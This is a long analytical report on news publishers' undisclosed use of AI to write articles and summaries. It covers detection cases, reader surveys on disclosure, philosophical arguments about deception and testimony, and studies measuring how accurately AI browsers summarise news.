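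A third name belonged to Ken Downey Jr., who now works for WHYY, the broadcaster that runs Billy Penn. The reporters were therefore covering a colleague, but he could easily confirm that neither the photograph nor the recent stories were his. It is less certain that AI wrote the stories. Billy Penn watched centraljersey.com and three Philadelphia-area sites for months and still presented AI authorship as a question in its headline.

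### How undisclosed AI writing comes to light

A site's output can suggest AI use when it publishes more stories than its writers could plausibly produce. This evidence is persuasive for Quartz but less so for Hoodline in Miami, where four bylines produced just over 100 stories in six days. That is about four stories a day per byline, which a person rewriting police press releases might manage.

Some publishers accidentally leave the model's remarks to its user in the article. A *Space Daily* story from April 2026 opened with "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The following month, a *Telegraph* article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping contained an offer of "two additional subheads". These remarks show that someone used AI, but not how much. When *Marie Claire Australia* left in a remark about a phrase sounding "more magazine-style", its publisher said the reporter had used AI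 only to refine the wording, as its policy allowed.

Invented authors are easier to expose, because a reporter can look for them. The Belgian broadcaster VRT found that "Claire De Wilde" was credited with almost half of *Marie Claire Belgique*'s articles in the first part of 2025, but it couldn't find her anywhere else. The publisher, Ventures Media, said it was testing articles written by AI and not reviewed by an editor. At the *Mississippi Free Press*, an editor had no doubts about a guest column until the writer sent an invoice under a different name.

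People who know a subject can detect AI-written text by its mistakes. The Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss saw that *Harper's Bazaar* had misdescribed the plot of his book, asked ChatGPT what the book was about, and got a similar description. The magazine's publisher later admitted that AI had been used. Eric Conklin, a local reporter at NJ.com, exposed an AI-written story that the aggregator NewsBreak had published about a murder that never happened.

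Copied errors are weaker evidence that an AI wrote a story, because they show that a publisher copied without checking, which people also do. Kennedy recounts in *Reuters exposes NewsBreak's Chinese ties and AI-based local news hallucinations* that NewsBreak also used AI to spread a second false murder story, but people at another news site had written it.

AI detectors are most useful for deciding where to look. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, received a suspicious interview request by email and ran it through a detector. He then scanned all 94 articles on the site that had sent it, The Wire by Acutus, and the detector classed 69% as entirely AI-generated. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the stronger proof was in the site's publicly accessible code, which revealed the whole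 automated system.

Newsroom staff can often spot undisclosed AI use that readers can't. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at the *Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, found her byline on a story that the paper's website had published during her honeymoon. "I did not write or review a word of it," she wrote on X. The site said it had added her name by mistake, and it credited the story instead to its "Express Desk", which uses AI. The site's owner, Advance Publications, had the second-highest share of flagged articles of any group in the newspaper audit.

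Most of these clues exist because a publisher pretended that a person had done the work. An aggregator without bylines has no fake reporter to look up, and publishing hundreds of items a day isn't unusual for one. Kagi's readers found proof in a public code repository, which most news products don't have.

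## What do readers say they want to be told?

Surveys, which reach a much wider public than the Hacker News discussion did, find that most people are uneasy about news made by AI and say they want to know when a newsroom uses AI. The evidence that they would read a disclosure or act on it is much weaker.

### Comfort with news made by AI

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is the latest yearly survey by a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. It covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to an online research note, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026. It used quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning,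 and weighted the answers.

*Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) uses an online panel whose members volunteered, so the researchers can't calculate a conventional margin of error. They treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. They also warn that such panels include too few people who are rarely online and too many who are well educated.

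*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that an average of 12% of people were very or somewhat comfortable with news produced entirely by AI. The figure was 19% for AI news with some human oversight and, according to fg-zettelkasten, 67% for news made by people. People in every country preferred human involvement, and commentary and opinion by AI made them especially uncomfortable.

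These attitudes have hardly changed. Coats (2026) notes in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* that the 12% figure is the same as in 2024. Comfort with AI under human oversight went from 21% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, too small a difference to count as a fall. Comfort with entirely human-made news rose from 62% to 67% over the same period, but the 2025 survey covered only six countries, and the three added in 2026 may account for some of the rise.

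Over the same year, weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT rose from 34% to 51% in the six countries, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). This greater familiarity has not yet made people more willing to have AI produce their news.

The 2025 survey also found that 43% were comfortable with news made mostly by a person with some help from AI. Adding human oversight to AI-made news raised comfort by only nine points, while putting a person in charge raised it by another 22. An aggregator that hired an editor to check its AI summaries might therefore reassure fewer readers than it hoped.

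Wanting disclosure is separate from being uncomfortable with AI-made news. Several Hacker News commenters were happy with AI summaries but still wanted to know when they were reading one. Other readers would rather publishers didn't use AI at all. Poynter (2025) reported on a study with the University of Minnesota in which 20% of Americans took that view, and nearly half did not want news from generative AI.

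### How often people notice AI in the news

Simon reports that 24% of people in the nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that content was made with AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI news summary. More people, 57%, had seen AI answers or summaries in places such as search engines.

These figures include only the AI summaries that people noticed and remembered. Someone who read an unlabelled AI summary and thought an editor had written it would have answered "no". The 20% figure could therefore be well below the share who read one, although some people may have mistaken human-written bullet points for AI.

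In the 2025 survey, 19% of people said they saw AI labels daily and 28% said weekly. These figures don't show that labels have become rarer, because the question was about how often people saw labels, not whether they had seen one in the past week. The figures were still low, given that 77% said they used news every day.

On average, 51% of respondents thought that news media used generative AI always or often, but only about 15% said they often or always suspected that a publisher had used it without a label. The share who suspected this was 30% in Argentina, 17% in the United States and around 10% in Japan and the European countries. Yet in the audit of American newspapers, 95 of the 100 AI-generated articles that the researchers read had no disclosure.

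### How many people want disclosure

The highest figure comes from Trusting News, a US organisation that advises journalists on how to earn trust. In its 2024 survey, about 94% of respondents wanted newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. The respondents were readers who chose to answer a questionnaire from newsrooms working with Trusting News. People who follow a news outlet closely enough to do that probably care more than most people about how it works, so the figure doesn't show that 94% of the public wants disclosure.

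It is also easy to say yes to the question, because respondents give up nothing by asking for disclosure, and few people will say they would rather not be told something. A harder question would have them choose, for example, between a short label and a shorter wait for the news, or between spending money on labelling and spending it on reporting.

*AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey of 227 people, whom a polling company recruited to match the Dutch population in age, gender and education. Of these, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI, instead of a human journalist, had written their news and they had not been informed. Another 21.5% disagreed, and the rest, almost one in five, did neither.

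That is a clear majority, but well below 94%. The difference may be due to the respondents, since the Dutch survey did not rely on newsrooms' own readers. It may also be due to the question, because a person can want disclosure without feeling manipulated when it is missing. The Dutch wording was also biased, because it supplied the word "manipulated", which some people might not have chosen themselves. The average answer was 4.92 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is only mild agreement.

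Piasecki and colleagues conclude that people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the AI text. They use this to criticise EU law, which exempts such text from disclosure if someone also takes editorial responsibility for it. But their question didn't mention an editor, so some respondents may have imagined text that nobody had checked, and might have answered differently if told it had been reviewed. The survey is therefore better evidence for disclosure in a fully automated product than for disclosure of AI drafts that an editor has checked.

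There is also disagreement about how much disclosure people want. According to *Transparency is important, but the public does not want AI labels everywhere* (2024), an interview published by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), people want labels "only when it is materially important". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but it fits with what people say about particular uses of AI. A reader who wants a newsroom to disclose an AI-written article may see no point in a label saying that software corrected the spelling.

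"Materially important" could refer either to the subject of the news or to the work that AI did. The Dutch respondents gave similar answers whether they had just seen a headline about a museum donation or one about immigration, which suggests that people want disclosure even when the news isn't controversial. But they were asked about news that AI had written, so their answers don't show that they would want disclosure for every small use of AI.

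### What people would do with the information

Piasecki and colleagues also tested whether a label changed what people planned to do. Each person saw one of the two headlines, with a note attributing the article to either a human journalist or AI. They then rated how likely they were to take various actions.

Across all the groups, 66.7% agreed that they would do nothing. The most popular action was talking about the article with other people, at 27.6%. 17.8% would report it as misleading, about 16% would share it on social media and 11.1% would pay for it. The AI label made no significant difference to any of these answers. The only significant difference was that people were more inclined to talk about immigration than about the museum.

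Labels may still have an effect. Each group had only about 50 people, too few to detect a modest change, and they were reacting to a headline they had no particular reason to care about. Piasecki and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated.

The survey then asked what control people wanted over news from the source they had just seen. Piasecki and colleagues report "moderately high agreement" with two options, filtering out that source (average score 3.85) and being able to report the article (3.90). They treat 3 as the midpoint, but the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale is 4. On average, people therefore leaned slightly against both options.

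An average can hide a sizeable minority with strong feelings, such as the 38.1% who wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation. But people who had seen the human label wanted such options about as much as people who had seen the AI label, so much of the demand seems to be for more control over news in general rather than a reaction to AI.

In 2025, among people who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often clicked the links to sources, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Simon and colleagues caution that people may misreport how often they click. If people exaggerate how careful they are, the true share who always or often click is below 33%.

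Convenience may explain some of the gap between what people say they want and what they do. In the 2026 survey, 64% of people asked why they used AI chose faster or easier answers, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. A reader who opens a five-minute digest to save time may want to know how the publisher made it but still not stop to read an explanation.

A label that most people ignore can still help the few who want to avoid AI text or are about to rely on a surprising claim. But a publisher can't assume that readers have read a notice just because they said they wanted one. Trusting News began testing disclosures on real news stories in 2025, which is a better way to find out what people do than asking them in advance.

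### What people want to know besides the fact of AI use

"Do you want to be told about AI?" combines several requests. The table separates them, using the invented summary about Harbour Bridge.

| What a reader might want to know | A possible answer for the Harbour Bridge summary |
|---|---|
| Whether the publisher used AI | Yes |
| What AI did | It grouped the reports and wrote the summary |
| Why the publisher used it | It has no reporters in Eastmere |
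| Whether a person checked the text | Nobody read it before publication |
| Who answers for errors | A named editor, with an address for corrections |
| What the sources were | One full article, one synopsis and one bare headline |

Readers learn little from being told that AI was used unless they are also told what it did. "We used AI" could mean that software corrected a reporter's commas or that it wrote every word. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that readers often misinterpret or ignore general labels such as "This article was created using AI", which don't convey what the AI did or how much oversight there was. People accept some uses of AI much more readily than others, so the most useful detail to add is probably what the AI did.

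There is little evidence that readers want long explanations. In the Dutch survey, 29.9% wanted more information about how the news was produced and distributed, while 45.4% did not. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also cites recent work in which people wanted openness about AI but trusted established news organisations to use it responsibly without giving technical details. A new aggregator can't count on that trust, so its readers may need to know more.

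A publisher's reasons for using AI may be the easiest part for readers to guess. In 2025, the share of people who expected AI to make news cheaper to produce was 39 percentage points higher than the share who expected the opposite. More people also expected AI to make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy, by 19 points, and less transparent than more transparent, by eight. A publisher that gives "innovation" as its reason is unlikely to persuade many people that cost had nothing to do with it. An honest reason could still be informative, such as that the publisher could not otherwise offer the news in 25 languages.

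Telling readers whether a person checked the text matters more, because they can't safely guess. Only 33% of people in the 2025 survey thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 25% in the United Kingdom and 44% in Argentina. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% believed such checks were routine, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it.

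When readers aren't told who checked a summary, they seem to rely on their general opinion of the news media. Those who trust a publisher may assume that somebody checked an automated summary when nobody did, and those who don't may dismiss a summary that an editor corrected line by line. Saying who checked the text would correct both mistakes if readers believed the statement.

The wish to know who answers for errors is harder to measure. In the Dutch survey, only 24.3% wanted to be able to talk to an editor, while more wanted to be able to complain. Piasecki and colleagues suggest that talking to an editor takes more effort. People may also care more about whether somebody corrects the mistake than about meeting the person responsible. Being able to report errors doesn't guarantee corrections, though. Users could report errors on Kagi's feedback forum for months before the company began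 to correct the stories.

Most people expect some news outlets to use AI more responsibly than others. In 2025, 43% expected large differences between outlets and 28% expected small ones. For these readers, knowing which organisation is behind a summary may be as informative as knowing that AI wrote it. This is a problem for aggregators, which display the names of publishers that had no part in writing or checking the summaries.

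The sources are the least studied item in the table. Piasecki and colleagues gave respondents seven options, none of which was seeing the sources. The best evidence that readers want them is still the complaints from Kagi's users, who wanted to see the full list without opening a menu. The clicking figures suggest that many readers would use such a list only occasionally. They might learn more at a glance from a note saying that the model had received only a headline, as happened with the *Ledger* story, than from another link.

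### Summaries compared with other uses of AI

People are most comfortable with AI when it works on text that somebody else has written. The 2025 survey asked about several tasks.

| Task for AI | Share of people comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translation | 53% |
| Rewriting an article for different audiences | 30% |
| Making a realistic image when no photograph exists | 26% |
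| Acting as an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

Rewriting an article for different audiences is the closest of these tasks to summarising. In both, people do the reporting and the model rewords it, though a summary also requires the model to decide what to leave out. If people see the two tasks the same way, roughly a third would be comfortable with AI summaries. That is well above the 12% who accept news made entirely by AI, but well below the figures for spelling and translation.

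The comparison is rough because respondents may have pictured different things. "News made entirely by AI" could suggest a program that invents events or one that condenses BBC reports, and a person who rejects the first might accept the second. Someone who accepts a rewritten article from a newspaper they know might still object if an outside company does the rewriting and keeps readers on its own site.

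Interviews and group discussions give some support for treating summaries as a middle case. The Reuters Institute's *Unpacking audience concerns about AI and news* found that people were most comfortable with AI helping journalists behind the scenes. They were less comfortable with AI delivering news in new formats, but some were open to it, especially if it improved their experience. A daily digest without clickbait, which many of Kagi's users praised, might be such an improvement.

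The subject matters too. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, people accept AI more readily for weather summaries, financial updates and sports recaps than for investigative reporting or sensitive subjects. An aggregator that covers all these subjects can't rely on that acceptance. It may use the same prompt for a football score and for an allegation against a city council, although readers have good reason to want more information about the second.

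In the 2025 survey, people who used AI for news themselves often wanted help with summarising, evaluating or rewriting it. Among those aged 18 to 24, 48% had used AI to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. In 2026, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, but only 9% of people in the six countries used it for news each week, and people who distrust it have presumably stayed away.

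These users know that an AI is writing for them, because they opened the chatbot and typed the request. Knowing this, they can ask it another question or open the original article. Someone scrolling through a news app has not chosen to read AI-written text, and may not realise that there was a choice.

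## Why would silence about AI authorship be wrong?

To show that silence about AI authorship is wrong, a critic has to identify some harm or unfairness in it. Readers' desire for disclosure is not enough, because people also want fewer ads, and hardly anyone thinks a news site wrongs them by showing some. Critics can make five arguments that silence is harmful or unfair, and only some of these depend on AI summaries containing errors.

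### Silence can mislead

1. Readers who see a news story, especially one with a byline or the word "we", infer that a person decided what it would say.
2. If a model wrote the story and nobody read it, that belief is false.
3. A publisher that knows its readers will form a false belief about its product, and could easily prevent it, should do so.
4. So the publisher should disclose that a model wrote the story.

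On this argument, a publisher can deceive readers without lying to them. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by stating something they believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. A publisher that says nothing about authorship hasn't stated anything false. But people can also deceive without a false statement, for example by wearing a police uniform when they aren't police officers. The same entry describes a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, that week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, although she went on a date with him the night before.

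The boyfriend draws the wrong conclusion because he assumes she is answering his question. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unstated meaning "implicature". Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, recalls Grice's example of a reference letter that says only that a student attends class regularly and uses grammatical English. The reader assumes the writer would have mentioned any real strengths, and concludes the student is weak. News readers may reason similarly. They expect a publisher to mention something as unusual as a story that no person wrote or read, so they take silence to mean that a person did.

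How readily readers infer that a person wrote the text depends on its presentation. A byline leaves little doubt, because it names a person. "We" is weaker evidence, since companies often use it for what their software does, as in "we process your payment in seconds". Readers could take the "we" in Kagi's "We then distill" to mean its staff or its software. The news format alone is weaker still, because it includes tables of share prices, which readers don't assume a person typed out. Prose suggests a human writer more strongly than a table does, because until recently only people could write it well.

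Some readers never wonder who wrote a summary, so they hold no false belief about it. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping such people uninformed is deception. The encyclopedia entry contrasts not knowing the capital of Estonia with believing that it is Riga. A reader who thinks an editor wrote the summary is mistaken, not just uninformed, and some philosophers hold that knowingly leaving such a mistake uncorrected is deception by omission. Many also hold that deception must be intentional, whereas people can mislead by accident. On that view, Kagi's first announcement misled some readers whether or not the company meant it to.

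Intent to mislead is easier to establish when a publisher designs the misleading wording. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system send drivers past its shops. The system has no intentions, but its directions are insincere because of how people designed it. Likewise, a publisher whose prompt tells the model to write "our reporters have learned" can't blame the model for the false impression.

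Defenders of silence can reply that the false belief won't last. Once most people expect software to write short summaries, readers will no longer take silence to mean that a person wrote them. Similarly, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" deceives no one if both of them understand this to mean that she doesn't want visitors. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, many people already thought that news media used AI routinely.

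This argument still holds, although the reply is right that it won't hold forever. In the same survey, far fewer people often suspected a publisher of using AI without a label, so many who believe that the industry uses AI don't seem to think that it was used for the story they are reading. People who know least about AI will probably be the last to stop assuming that a person wrote the story, and silence would continue to mislead them.

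Another reply is that newspapers already print rewritten copy from agencies such as the Associated Press, which readers may wrongly assume the paper's own staff reported. But those readers are still right that a journalist did the work, even if they are wrong about which one. Putting a staff reporter's name on lightly edited agency copy is also misleading, so it is a poor precedent for doing the same with AI text.

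### A report needs someone to vouch for it

Most people know most of the news through testimony, which means that they believe it because someone told them.

1. When people believe a news report, they trust someone to have judged it true and to answer for it if it is false.
2. A model can't answer for anything.
3. If nobody read the summary, no person has judged it true.
4. So a publisher that stays silent invites readers to trust someone who isn't there.

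Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier argued that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but aren't betrayed when one breaks. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* similarly contrasts a car that breaks down with the salesman who deceived its buyer.

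For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and that they will do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A hungry colleague may come to rely on the leftovers without trusting the person to provide them, because the person never made a commitment to do so. Hawley's account suits news better than Baier's, which holds that people who trust someone expect that person to act out of goodwill. Few readers suppose that an editor cares about them personally, and Onora O'Neill and others have objected that we can trust people, including strangers, without presuming their goodwill.

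Hawley allows that a commitment can be implicit or come with a role. A publisher plausibly makes such a commitment when it calls its product news and invites people to depend on it. Kagi seemed to withdraw part of that commitment by asking readers to verify important information, but it asked this in a line at the bottom of an "about" page, which can't easily undo the promises in its launch announcement.

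Nickel thinks the model can't make the commitment itself. On this view, software can author original sentences but can't vouch for them, because it can't take responsibility for what it said. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further, arguing that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person accepts responsibility for it. They compare AI to the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red" at red things. Even if the parrot is always right, it isn't making a claim, and anyone who relies on it has to answer for doing so.

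Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, are less strict and propose the term "quasi-testimony" for a machine's words when its designers have made them resemble a person's testimony and they meet similar standards. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's example of an airline passenger who learns that the voice announcing departure times is automated, but has no less reason to believe the times than before.

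The airport example supports a strong reply to the testimony argument: what matters is whether a report is accurate and who answers for it. A publisher could vouch for its whole system, as an airport does for its announcements, and accept the blame for mistakes. Nickel calls this "proxy speech" and compares it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She chooses the brand, but he is responsible for the purchase. Ghostwriting works similarly. A speechwriter may write every word of a politician's speech, but the politician adopts it and has to defend it. If readers know who answers for a news summary, they may not need to know who or what wrote it.

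The comparison with a politician's speech works less well when nobody at the publisher reads the summary before publishing it, because the politician has at least seen the speech. Nobody checks each automated airport announcement either, but the software puts times and gate numbers into fixed sentences, so the airport knows in advance what kind of thing it will announce. A news model writes new sentences every time, so a publisher that hasn't read them doesn't know what it is vouching for.

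Freiman and Miller consider a similar objection, that a manufacturer vouches for its thermometers in general but not for the particular reading a father gets when he checks his daughter for fever. Freiman and Miller reply that people who pass on messages are often in the same position. In their example, a police constable asks after his wife through a chain of neighbours, and the paperboy who brings back the answer "She's fine" is responsible only for repeating it correctly. An aggregator that claims only to pass on what others have reported still can't promise to have done so correctly if nobody has compared the summary with its sources.

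Responsibility must also be public for readers to benefit from it. Nickel warns that a company may use its software to "muddy the waters", for example by refusing to honour ticket prices that its automated sales system agreed to. Similarly, a publisher that is silent about AI can take credit for its summaries until one is wrong, then blame the model. If it instead names a responsible person and corrects mistakes openly, it answers much of the testimony argument. The argument therefore supports telling readers who is responsible for a summary more strongly than it supports telling them that AI wrote it.

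### Readers need to know what to check

1. Readers can't check every sentence, so they have to choose which ones to check.
2. Models make different mistakes from people.
3. Readers who think a person wrote the text will look for the wrong mistakes.
4. So the publisher should tell them that a model wrote it.

This argument is about calibration, which means trusting a source as much as it deserves. To show that people and machines make different mistakes, Freiman and Miller describe a man whose credit card was charged US$81 billion for a tank of petrol. No human cashier would have done that, but anyone who sees such an absurd error will notice it. An LLM's errors usually sound reasonable, like the invented claim that Eastmere's councillors put off bridge repairs to save money. A person summarising the *Ledger*'s story from its headline would at least know that they hadn't read the article.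 People and LLMs do make different mistakes, and readers need more warning about the LLM's because they can't spot them from the text alone.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whom Freiman and Miller quote, argued that a person who relies on a thermometer is only as justified as their own reasons for trusting it, such as its track record or its maker's reputation. Readers who don't know they are relying on a model can't ask about its track record.

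At least one journalist has disclosed using spelling suggestions, although defenders of silence say that nobody discloses a spell-checker. In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in July 2026, Anika Collier Navaroli reports following spelling suggestions, getting help from autocomplete with the word "chagrin" and asking ChatGPT for synonyms. This disclosure is thorough, but it doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt, because the tools changed only the wording, not the facts.

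Navaroli also describes a more important use of AI, which was to check a story. While planning an earlier column, the journalist vaguely remembered reading about a reporter who had trained an LLM on their own blog. Google's AI Overview confirmed the story, but Google's Gemini model couldn't provide a source for it, so Navaroli dropped it. Had it stayed in, a column written entirely by a person would have included a false claim that a model had confirmed. To judge how much to trust a text, then, readers need to know about tools that can add, change or confirm a claim. A model that writes summaries can do this in every sentence, unlike a spell-checker, which rarely does it at all.

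A defender of silence might also say that readers care how often a publisher is wrong, not how it works. An error rate would indeed help readers more than the word "AI" would, but where a publisher doesn't provide one, knowing that a model wrote the text is a rough substitute. That knowledge would stop being useful if models' mistakes became as rare as a careful editor's and similar in kind.

### Some people refuse AI text on principle

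1. Some people don't want to read AI-written news, however accurate it is.
2. They are entitled to avoid it.
3. They can't avoid it if they can't recognise it.
4. So publishers should say when a model wrote the text.

People who refuse to read AI text may object to an undisclosed AI summary even if it is well written, just as a vegetarian who is served soup made with beef stock has a complaint even if the soup is delicious. They may object to AI's effect on journalists' jobs, for instance, or agree with the Kagi user who thought AI summaries were "killing the internet".

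People have countless preferences, and a preference creates a duty only if there are further reasons to respect it. Some readers might like to avoid articles by supporters of a particular political party, but nobody expects publishers to print their writers' voting records. There are further reasons to disclose AI authorship, because many people care about it, it concerns how the publisher made the product, and disclosing it takes one sentence and invades nobody's privacy. If a publisher objects that readers would leave if they found out, it is admitting that the information matters to their choice.

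Some companies already treat human authorship as a selling point. *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse* (Pachal, 2026) cites the radio company iHeartMedia, which promises "Guaranteed Human" programming, and the Apple TV series *Pluribus*, whose credits say that humans made it. The Canadian news outlet The Tyee has banned AI from its journalism. Pachal considers this stronger evidence than a survey because the companies are betting that their customers want human work, although the companies could be wrong.

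These examples also suggest an alternative to AI labels. Sellers label kosher food but don't have to label other food as non-kosher. Publishers that use only human writers could likewise say so, and people who refuse to read AI text could choose those publishers. This might become the sensible arrangement if AI writes most news. For now, few publishers make such a promise, so anyone who strictly avoids AI text would also have to give up a lot of news written by people.

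The argument from choice also applies however common AI text becomes, because people can know that it is everywhere and still want to avoid it.

### Reporters lose credit for their work

1. The reporters who discovered the facts deserve credit for them.
2. When an aggregator presents a summary as its own work, readers give the credit to the aggregator.
3. Disclosing that a model compiled the summary from other outlets' reporting would correct this.
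4. So the aggregator should disclose it.

The third premise is weak because it combines two disclosures, who reported the news and whether an AI wrote the summary. Outlets and reporters get credit when the summary names them, whoever wrote it, and an AI label alone does not credit them. Newspapers were also rewriting one another's stories long before LLMs existed. News agencies sell their copy for that purpose, but a rival newspaper gets a mention at best. AI has made the old complaint about aggregation more urgent by making rewriting so easy, but disclosing the AI would not resolve it.

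Silence about AI can also harm reporters by exposing them to blame for a model's errors. A link after a sentence suggests that the reporter's article supports it. If the model invented the claim, readers who assume that an editor carefully summarised the article will think the reporter got it wrong. Hoodline, for example, credited *Miami New Times* in a story that went beyond what the newspaper had reported. Readers who know that a model wrote the summary can recognise that the error may be the model's.

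### An accurate summary with full citations

Silence about AI authorship is hardest to criticize when the summary has nothing wrong in it. Suppose the *Ledger* had supplied its full article about Harbour Bridge, and the model wrote four true sentences, each linked to an article that supports it and names its reporter. The summary has no label or byline, and nobody read it before publication. A reader comes away with only true beliefs about the bridge.

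The reporters are credited, and nobody will blame them for an invented claim. They may still lose visits and income, but an AI label wouldn't change that.

The calibration argument also seems to fail when a summary is accurate, because there is no mistake for the reader to miss, but neither the reader nor the publisher knows this. Freiman and Miller mention a well-known philosophical example about a region full of fake barns. A traveller who happens to look at the only real one correctly believes that it is a barn, but doesn't know it, because any of the fakes would have produced the same belief. Someone who reads one accurate summary among many flawed ones is in a similar position. Silence about this summary did the reader no harm, but the publisher applies the same policy to thousands of others. The calibration argument therefore still counts against the policy, but only if some of those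 summaries contain errors that readers wouldn't expect.

The argument about misleading readers still holds, because the false belief is about who wrote the summary, not about the bridge. Even an accurate summary involves choices, such as whether to mention the extra ferries or the warning to the council. A reader who thinks an editor weighed those choices has been given a false reason to accept them. But this summary has no byline and doesn't use "we", so many readers may have no belief about its author. In their case, the publisher's silence is at most a small failing. It would be more serious if the page looked like the work of a newsroom.

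The testimony argument is harder to judge. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that two identical texts can differ in value to a reader. When a person wrote the text, readers can ask what the writer meant, see whether the writer has a change of mind, and remember how often the writer has been right. The writer also puts some reputation at risk. None of this is true of a text that a model wrote and nobody adopted as their own.

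That argument is convincing for an essay, where readers want to know how someone thinks, but less so for four sentences about a bridge. Readers of the summary mainly want to know whether to take the ferry. The *Courier*'s reporter is already accountable for reporting the closure, and the citations let readers trust that reporter. They lack only someone to vouch that the summary matches the articles, which it does in this case, though the publisher was lucky.

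The argument from choice survives intact. People who refuse AI text on principle weren't objecting to errors, so an accurate summary doesn't answer them.

### The same summary with an editor or an invented author

Suppose an editor compared every line of an unlabelled summary with the articles before publishing it. For Sparrow and Flenady, this would turn the model's output into a claim that a person has to justify. They add that whoever vouches for a machine usually needs some way to assess whether it is working properly. Checking the articles gives the editor a way to do that, but an editor who approves a new story every few seconds has no time to check them.

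If an editor has really checked the summary, most of the case against silence disappears. Readers who assumed that a person had judged the text are right, and are mistaken only about who chose the words, as they might be with a politician's speech. Freiman (2024) reserves the term "AI-testimony" for output that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, which would exclude this summary. Pachal's argument that newsrooms need a named person whom readers can hold responsible, not a disclosure policy, is most persuasive in a case like this. But an editor who checks that each line is supported may still miss an important fact that the model left out.

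A label that said only "AI-generated" could even mislead readers of a carefully edited summary. They would expect the publisher to mention an editor if there was one, so they would conclude that nobody had checked the text, much as readers draw a conclusion from what Grice's reference letter leaves out. The publisher can avoid this problem by mentioning both the AI and the editor, as AllSides does. People who refuse to read AI text would still want to know that an AI wrote the summary. Their preference is a good reason to tell them, but probably not enough to make silence about a carefully edited summary a serious wrong.

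Finally, suppose that the publisher adds the byline "Laura Finch, transport correspondent" to the same accurate, edited text, and Laura Finch does not exist. Every sentence about the bridge is still true, but the byline is a lie under the traditional definition, because the publisher knows it is false and intends readers to believe it. A pen name is different, because a real person wrote the work and can answer for it. Hoodline's invented names are harder to classify, since they appeared beside an AI badge and the company may not have expected readers to believe the names were real.

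Wider use of AI wouldn't excuse the byline, because readers will still take a named correspondent to be a person. The editor's careful work doesn't excuse it either, because someone who avoids AI text may choose the story because Laura Finch's name is on it, and a reader with a question about the bridge will address it to her.

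## How often are AI news summaries wrong?

The error rate depends on the model's task and on what counts as an error. Chatbots that answer news questions usually have to find their own sources, but Kagi News and similar aggregators give the model the articles to summarise. Tests in which models summarise supplied text are therefore a better guide to how often these aggregators are wrong.

### Summaries of supplied text

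*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, the researchers' software opened 13,777 political news articles from 15 US outlets in each browser and saved the 41,331 summaries. The LLM GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and compared every sentence with the article.

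On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor ruled out the other 14.7%. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. The outlet's politics made almost no difference.

A model's grades of other models may be unreliable, so Xia and colleagues had people label 880 sentences from 90 summaries. The human labels matched GPT-5.5's for 94% of the sentences. An annotator also sorted the 163 sentences that the articles contradicted or didn't support.

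| What was wrong with the sentence | Number out of 880 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It credited a statement or action to the wrong person or group | 51 | Local officials got credit for details that only one rights advocate had given |
| It overstated or over-interpreted the article | 37 | It spelled out a motive that the article only implied |
| It used inaccurate wording | 27 | Trump "has made few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley became no attempts |
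| It added true background | 19 | It noted that two stock indexes were Indian |
| It used something else on the web page | 19 | It took a town's name from the title of an embedded video |
| It contained a made-up claim | 9 | It added a Michigan court case that the article never mentioned |
| It corrected the article | 1 | It gave the right title for Anthony Fauci's book |

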